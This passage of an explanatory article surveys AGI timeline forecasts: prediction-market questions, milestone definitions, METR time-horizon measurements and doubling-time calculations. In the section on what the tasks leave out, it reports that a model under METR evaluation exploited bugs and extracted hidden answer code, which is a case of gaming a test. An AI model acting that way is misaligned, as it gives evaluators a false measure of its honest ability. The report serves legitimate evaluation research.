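| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

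Between August 2025 and July 2026, the weak date moved later by 16 months, although AI systems were improving quickly on most tests. The strong date moved later by only three months.

Forecasters have offered only partial explanations. In March 2025 a trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. When that market opened, the Metaculus median for the weak question was October 18, 2025, so the date had already moved later once. On the strong question, Metaculus lets users vote on what could change the date. In March 2026 the most popular factors were a Chinese war with Taiwan, with 84 votes, and strong American regulation of AI companies, with 52, neither of which concerns a particular test.

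A simpler explanation, though still a conjecture, is that time passed and the question did not resolve. The August 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance by January 9, 2026 and a 50% chance by April 19, 2027. A straight line between those points gives about 36% by late July 2026. If the question had not resolved by then, the new median would be the date that splits the remaining 64% in half. That is the 68% point (36% + 32%) on the original curve, or about July 2029. The actual median was August 2028, almost a year earlier. So forecasters may well have become more optimistic about AI during the year, but the lack of a resolution moved the median later by more than their optimism moved it earlier.

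The straight line is crude, and a system may have been able to pass even though the question has not resolved. Some forecasters may also have moved their dates later because they concluded that nobody was going to organise the Turing test, even if they thought the technology was ahead of schedule.

By autumn, the median forecast for the weak question was almost a year earlier than in July, and the median for the strong question was about two years earlier. Astra may have changed people's minds. That would make sense for the weak question, because Astra is good at learning games. It is more puzzling for the strong question, since none of Astra's best-known results involved a robot. Forecasters might expect better AI researchers to speed up robotics. Or they might be answering the question in the title, "When will we have general AI?", without thinking much about the requirement to assemble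 a model Ferrari.

Metaculus users also expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, which supports the second possibility. Counting from the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the strong question. A superintelligence ought to be able to build a model car, or at least to instruct a robot that can. Medians do not strictly add up this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the strong one. Still, it is hard to believe that many forecasters deliberately predicted a superintelligence that would be unable to build a model car for most of a year.

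### A market on the Turing test

*AGI When?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, resolves to the year in which an AI exists that could pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. It has no exam or robotics requirement. Traders buy shares in an answer, which pay out if it proves correct, so the price is an estimate of the answer's probability. Manifold uses the question for the AGI countdown clock on its AI page.

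The market refers traders to a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett for possible rules. Under those rules, an AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five humans, the AI passes if half the judges rank it above at least one of them, even if the other half rank it last. If judges could not tell the AI from a person, on average only one in six would rank it last. The pass mark is therefore lower than "indistinguishable from a human" suggests, even with long conversations and expert judges.

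Manifold's headline date can mislead too, because it is an average and the last option, 2049, stands for that year and every later one. The market showed an "expected" year of 2034 in May 2025 and 2046 later. If traders give a 60% chance to 2030 and 40% to 2049, the median is 2030 but the average is almost 2038. One trader noticed this gap when the headline year was 2031, although the years up to 2029 already had 62% of the probability.

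An average of 2046 means that most of the probability must have been near the end of the scale. Traders may have thought AI would be unable to pass before the late 2040s, which would be odd after GPT-4.5, or a few people may have made strange trades in a market with little at stake. Traders may instead have thought that nobody would hold the test. One had already asked in the comments when the tests would take place, and another had replied that none seemed to be planned.

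A third trader argued that no company would train an AI to lie as much as the Turing test requires. Someone else might, given an open model and enough money. But a company that trains its models to admit that they are AI has little reason to train one to pass, and its models could do a lawyer's work for years without passing. In that case, the test would give too late a date for general ability.

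Supporters of a long test with informed judges accept that it is demanding. In Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader reports general agreement that passing such a test is necessary for AGI, though perhaps not sufficient. The trader compares several hours of expert questioning with a trial of a remote worker. The comparison is fair for knowledge and quick reasoning, but two hours of conversation cannot show whether the candidate would still remember a client's instructions months later.

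### Markets on an announcement

A company's announcement is much easier to check than a Turing test. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* would resolve to yes if OpenAI, or a top executive such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman, made the claim that year. A similar Metaculus question, on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release, resolved to no.

Even this can be ambiguous. If the Manifold market had covered 2026, Brockman's "I think we're there" at the Astra briefing would probably have been enough to resolve it yes. But according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. Traders who had bet on no could have argued that he was describing a feeling, not claiming that AGI had arrived.

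The larger problem is that such a market forecasts what a company will say. Two traders in the 2025 market were discussing incentives when one expected no claim for a few years because of the reported $100 billion profit threshold, and the other replied that executives only had to make the claim. When OpenAI's deal with Microsoft changed in April 2026, a sensible trader could have raised the probability of a claim without learning anything about OpenAI's models.

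Metaculus' questions can also resolve on a mistaken claim, since a developer's statement is enough to resolve them. The statement has to be credible and concern the listed tests, so Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" would not count. But a developer could sincerely and wrongly say that its robot would be able to assemble the model Ferrari, as one of the tests requires.

### Passing the tests without being general

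A system could also pass every test in the strong question and still be something few people would call AGI. The kit's name has been public for years, so a company could train a robot on that kit or similar ones. None of the four tests requires weeks of work or involves a colleague who changes her mind. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question will not be general enough to count as AGI. But only seven people had traded, and the market's creator decides the answer based on what he or she feels comfortable calling AGI.

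Forecasters seem to consider broader definitions of AGI harder to meet. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* gave a 3% chance that there would be a system that could in theory do any intellectual task a person can. A month later, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance by November 11, 2026. The deadlines are only seven weeks apart, so most of the gap must come from the definitions or from differences between the two groups.

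Metaculus could remove much of the uncertainty by running its tests every year, without replacing them with a panel's vote like the one the Forecasting Research Institute uses. The Winograd questions, the SAT, MMLU, APPS and the Atari game would cost little to run compared with a robot test or a proper Turing test. Forecasters would at least know which criteria systems had failed and which nobody had tested.

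A serious Turing test may take place in any case. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass one by 2029, and traders on Manifold expect Long Bets, which holds the stakes, to arrange it. The traders disagree about what should happen if the AI loses because it is obviously cleverer than the humans in the test. One suggested that Kapor would go against the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory. Another replied that Kapor had bet on how hard it is to imitate a human, and that an AI that seems too clever has failed to do so.

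## The milestones used in timeline models

Timeline modelers, who calculate a date from trends in AI progress, usually forecast something other than AGI, because an AI could meet one definition of AGI but not another. For example, it could win Ray Kurzweil's bet by imitating a person convincingly and still be unable to do that person's job. Some modelers choose a narrower milestone, such as AI that can take over the programming at an AI company, because there is already plenty of data on how well AI writes code. Others choose a milestone with larger consequences because they want to predict those consequences.

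Neither kind of target requires anyone to decide whether a system is "general". Sarma and colleagues take a similar approach to policy. They suggest that once AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or substantially automates more than half of AI research, governments should rethink any plans that assume slow progress.

### Transformative AI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One very general system might do that, and so might a collection of narrow systems that together transformed medicine, energy and manufacturing.

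His colleague Ajeya Cotra needed a version she could put into a model, so in a 2020 report she defined the milestone as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, roughly the speedup that the Industrial Revolution brought. Growth would rise from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. The economy would double in about three years at 25% growth, compared with 23 years at 3%.

Cotra's definition assumes people use the software wherever it would be profitable. She is therefore forecasting when the capability will exist, the first of RAND's three stages, while Karnofsky's wording refers to the change in society itself. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone would pay for it. Her median estimate was about 2050 in 2020 and about 2040 in 2022.

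### Milestones for AI research and expert work

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The group's first main milestone is the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

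The definition compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI, so a company could have an automated coder and still sensibly keep every engineer. Suppose a company's engineers could complete 100 features a month without AI, and its AI could complete 105 without them. The company would have an automated coder even if the two together completed 2,000. That is 20 times what the engineers could complete alone, which fits Kokotajlo's estimate that AI will make engineers about 20 times as fast by the time the milestone arrives.

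The project defines its next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, by a similar test for research. AI passes if a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is a much broader milestone, which requires AI to be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI in its charts.

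OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that can carry out larger research projects by itself. OpenAI's brief description doesn't specify how large the projects must be or how often the system may fail. The date is a goal, which differs from a forecast because OpenAI can spend more to reach it and can decide whether it has succeeded.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers "AGI" imprecise and prefers "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and works by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that such systems would emerge by late 2026 or early 2027.

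Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to test and concludes that it is unlikely to come true. Evidence from late 2026 supports this conclusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR, which measures time horizons, that their research was still advancing mainly with AI assistance and that little of it was fully autonomous. If Anthropic already had millions of Nobel-level AI workers, it would presumably use them for more than assistance.

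The table runs roughly from the least demanding milestone to the most demanding.

| Milestone | Work covered | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Software engineering at an AI company | AI alone is worth more than the human engineers without AI |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | AI research | Carries out larger projects by itself |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research | AI alone is worth more than the world's best researchers without AI |
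| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Most intellectual fields | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and available in millions of fast copies |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as the best human experts |
| Transformative AI | Any | Changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution |

Parts of this order are uncertain. OpenAI's automated researcher could arrive before the automated coder if it completed research projects but handled old, badly documented code so poorly that the company would still choose its engineers over its AI. Powerful AI could arrive before TED-AI because it covers fewer fields, or after it if the first TED-AI ran too slowly, or on too little hardware, to meet Amodei's conditions on speed and number of copies.

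Transformative AI has no fixed place in the order. It might come before TED-AI if narrower systems raise economic growth enough, or decades after if society is slow to reorganise around TED-AI. The most certain part of the order is that TED-AI should not come before the superhuman AI researcher, because AI research is a cognitive task. Even this assumes a company can afford to run enough copies of the AI to replace its staff.

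### How METR measures a time horizon

Most timeline models of 2025 and 2026 rely on METR's time horizon. METR has human experts do a set of tasks, mainly in software, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to their successes and failures. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. The number b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

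The horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in 40 minutes. It also might not be able to replace an employee for 12 hours, since an employee's day includes interruptions, vague requests and colleagues who change their minds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpreted the original chart.

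Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter time horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about five and a half times the second. If GPT-5 failed at a constant rate per minute of task, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes, so it was less reliable on short tasks than that assumption implies.

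Those two figures give a b of about 0.8, and the same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. This estimate is unreliable because a few faulty test tasks could produce most of the failures at that end of the curve.

### From a horizon to a date

A simple forecast needs a starting horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Suppose that an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings is

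log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4

If each doubling takes four months, the doublings needed to reach one work-year take about 30 months and end in summer 2028. Requiring three work-years, or 6,000 hours, adds log₂(3), or 1.6, doublings, which take about six more months. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

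| Doubling time | One work-year (7.4 doublings) | Three work-years (9.0 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 22 months, late 2027 | 26 months, spring 2028 |
| 4 months | 30 months, summer 2028 | 36 months, early 2029 |
| 196 days | 48 months, early 2030 | 58 months, late 2030 |

The forecast date depends more on the choice of trend than on the choice of target. Switching from the faster METR trend to the slower one delays the date for a one-year horizon by about 26 months, while tripling the target delays the date by five to ten months. Errors in the starting value matter even less. METR's revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, a revision of that size shifts the date by less than three months.

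The required success rate makes a larger difference. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, an eighth of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. A factor of eight is three doublings, so an employer who wanted 80% success on tasks of one work-year would have to wait until summer 2029, a year longer than one who accepted 50%.

All these calculations assume that the doubling time stays the same. Some forecasters expect it to shrink, partly because AI may speed up AI research and partly because very long tasks may need few skills beyond those needed for somewhat shorter ones. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the one-year horizon arrives after about 22 months instead of 30. All the doublings, however many, fit within 40 months of the start (4 / 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite on a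 definite date. This kind of growth is called superexponential.

One commenter on tdo's post pointed out in 2025 that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. Claude Mythos set a new record the following May, but it was still only about three hours. This is evidence against that particular line more than against superexponential growth in general, since a curve that turned upward later would have fit the results.

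### What the tasks leave out

METR has mostly used self-contained tasks that a program can score. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check, and a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work.

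Applying those ratios to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would give 240 hours for the easily checked tasks and four to six hours for ordinary company work. The forecast date for a one-year horizon would then be about 17 months earlier for the easily checked tasks and four to six months later for company work.

Cheating is a newer difficulty. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how testers detected and treated cheating. Counting successful cheats as successes overstates what the model can do honestly, but counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating.

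The best models had also begun to exceed what the tasks could reliably measure. METR regarded horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with the suite it was using in May, because the suite had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published on November 20, covers much longer and more open-ended tasks.

According to Newsroom America, the update found continued exponential progress on some abilities but much weaker results on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for forecasts of AI research because someone has to decide which question deserves a month of expensive experiments before anyone can check the answer.

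### The forecasts of April 2026

The AI Futures Project's model uses the required horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for software improvements that get more out of the same hardware. The model then projects how effective compute will grow, including the effect of AI's own contribution to research.

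In April the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had previously estimated the doubling time at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, because METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend and new models had kept up with it.

Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The shorter doubling time brings it forward by about another 15 months, if the horizon has about ten doublings to go. Together, the two changes slightly exceed the shift he reported, which is as close as one could expect from a simple trend. About a third of the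 shift would then come from the lower horizon requirement and the rest from the shorter doubling time.

Most of the two-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts must come from choices that are harder to measure than doubling times, such as the required horizon and how soon growth speeds up. They forecast the same milestone with the same model, so the gap doesn't come from different definitions. Their doubling times differ by half a month, which adds up to only five months over ten doublings.

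Such choices can be unstable. In a comment on the forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster first placed their own view between the two, then looked again and moved close to Lifland's. The forecaster expected the automated coder somewhat sooner than Lifland did and TED-AI somewhat later, but said these views were not very stable.

### Replacing the time horizon

By August the modellers had lost some confidence in their main input, the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways of estimating the date.

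The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. In its simplest form the method is

months to go = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift (U₀) at 2, the uplift at which an automated coder exists (U₁) at 20, and the doubling time (D) at 5 months. These values give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

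The weak point is U₀, because estimates of today's uplift differ so much. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027, 1.2 gives May 2029 and 1.04 gives spring 2030. By contrast, raising the final uplift from 20 to the full model's 32 adds less than four months. Using uplift is an improvement on using the time horizon, because researchers could measure the most important unknown today.

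The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The modellers extend that trend to guess how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder. Because prices, spare computing power and fashion also affect revenue, the modellers give this method less weight than uplift.

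Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The methods are less independent than they look, because he chose the uncertain numbers in each. Lifland and colleagues say they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

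### If nobody slows down

Since the August update, every date has been conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for political or other non-technical delays, but some forecasters had been assuming there would be none.

That is a reasonable choice for people who want to know how much a slowdown would change, but readers can easily mistake the result for a forecast of what will happen. Suppose someone gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a serious slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a serious slowdown is 40% likely. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. A slowdown was a real possibility by then, because Amodei himself had called for a slower pace.

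### The jump in November

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on November 5. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae reports the figure as 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

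This surprised the modellers. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress substantially. Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

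This is much earlier than the 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and the difference in definitions cannot explain the gap. TED-AI has to match the best experts, which is if anything harder than matching the 90th-percentile professional, the panel's standard. The panel answered six months earlier, but the two groups also seem to have very different views about how fast AI can improve.

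The modellers tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

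The February date is the least convincing. It comes from a small minority of simulated futures that the model had given a very low probability, and the modellers were still trying to work out why the model had been wrong. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. The simpler extrapolations depend less on the faulty model, but they all assume that a recent trend will continue.

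### How good is the new evidence?

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's report because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needed far more and better evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

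The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in speed. An earlier Anthropic estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 only when METR included the company's unreleased models.

METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. The report justifies moving the dates earlier, but it is weak evidence for moving Lifland's median by three years in three months.

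### Coding is not general ability

Many critics object that progress in coding is weak evidence about progress in other kinds of work. Developers can check code automatically, and METR's results on judgement suggest that skill at tasks that can be checked this way does not fully carry over to other work.

The modellers mostly accept this but reply that AI does not have to be good at everything at first. If it can take over AI research, it can help build the systems that do everything else. This is why Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to TED-AI. That is plausible for work that AI can practise on a computer, but less so for jobs with slow feedback, such as running a school.

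In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the forecasts fail even within software, using data on how OpenAI and Google staff actually use AI. He finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart predicted.

If real work were only two or three times as hard as METR's tasks, as Redwood Research estimated, the dates would be a few months later. Redwood Research did not think the gap was growing rapidly, but Naam thinks it grows every month, which would lengthen the doubling time and could delay the dates by years. One weakness of his data is that people give a better assistant harder and vaguer jobs, so success rates in daily use could stay flat while the AI improved. Testers could separate the two effects by giving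 each new model the same sample of old company tasks.

Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, while METR's comes from Anthropic, which Naam says has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. The companies may be progressing at different speeds, but it would be more surprising if one had doubled its pace and the others had gained almost nothing from similar tools.

### Faster coding and faster research

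An AI that excels at coding speeds up only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of which are spent writing code. The other 70 are spent choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding 20 times as fast, Kokotajlo's figure for an automated coder, the project takes 71.5 days, so research is only 1.4 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, research would be 1.43 times as fast.

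Lifland and colleagues' model treats research taste separately from coding, and their forecast for 2027 is for AI that can replace researchers as well as engineers. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. The model also allows for the time companies need to train new systems before they benefit from better methods. Halstead added a 25% chance of a six-month minimum between the automated coder and TED-AI, in case some step in research cannot be sped up.

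They also reply that METR estimated the overall pace of progress. Making the whole process 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because experiments still need chips and time. In the invented project, no improvement in coding could speed up the whole process that much. If METR's figure is right, either coding takes up far more of the work at Anthropic than in that project, or AI already helps with much besides coding. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

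Before METR's report, a critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that measured uplift was only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted for that date. The claim that reality was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace relied mostly on benchmarks and data centres. The scenario's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. This revenue growth shows that customers value the products, but a company can earn billions from customer service and office software without speeding up its own research.

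Zvi thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, and that the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast too far. But he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming no attempt to slow down.
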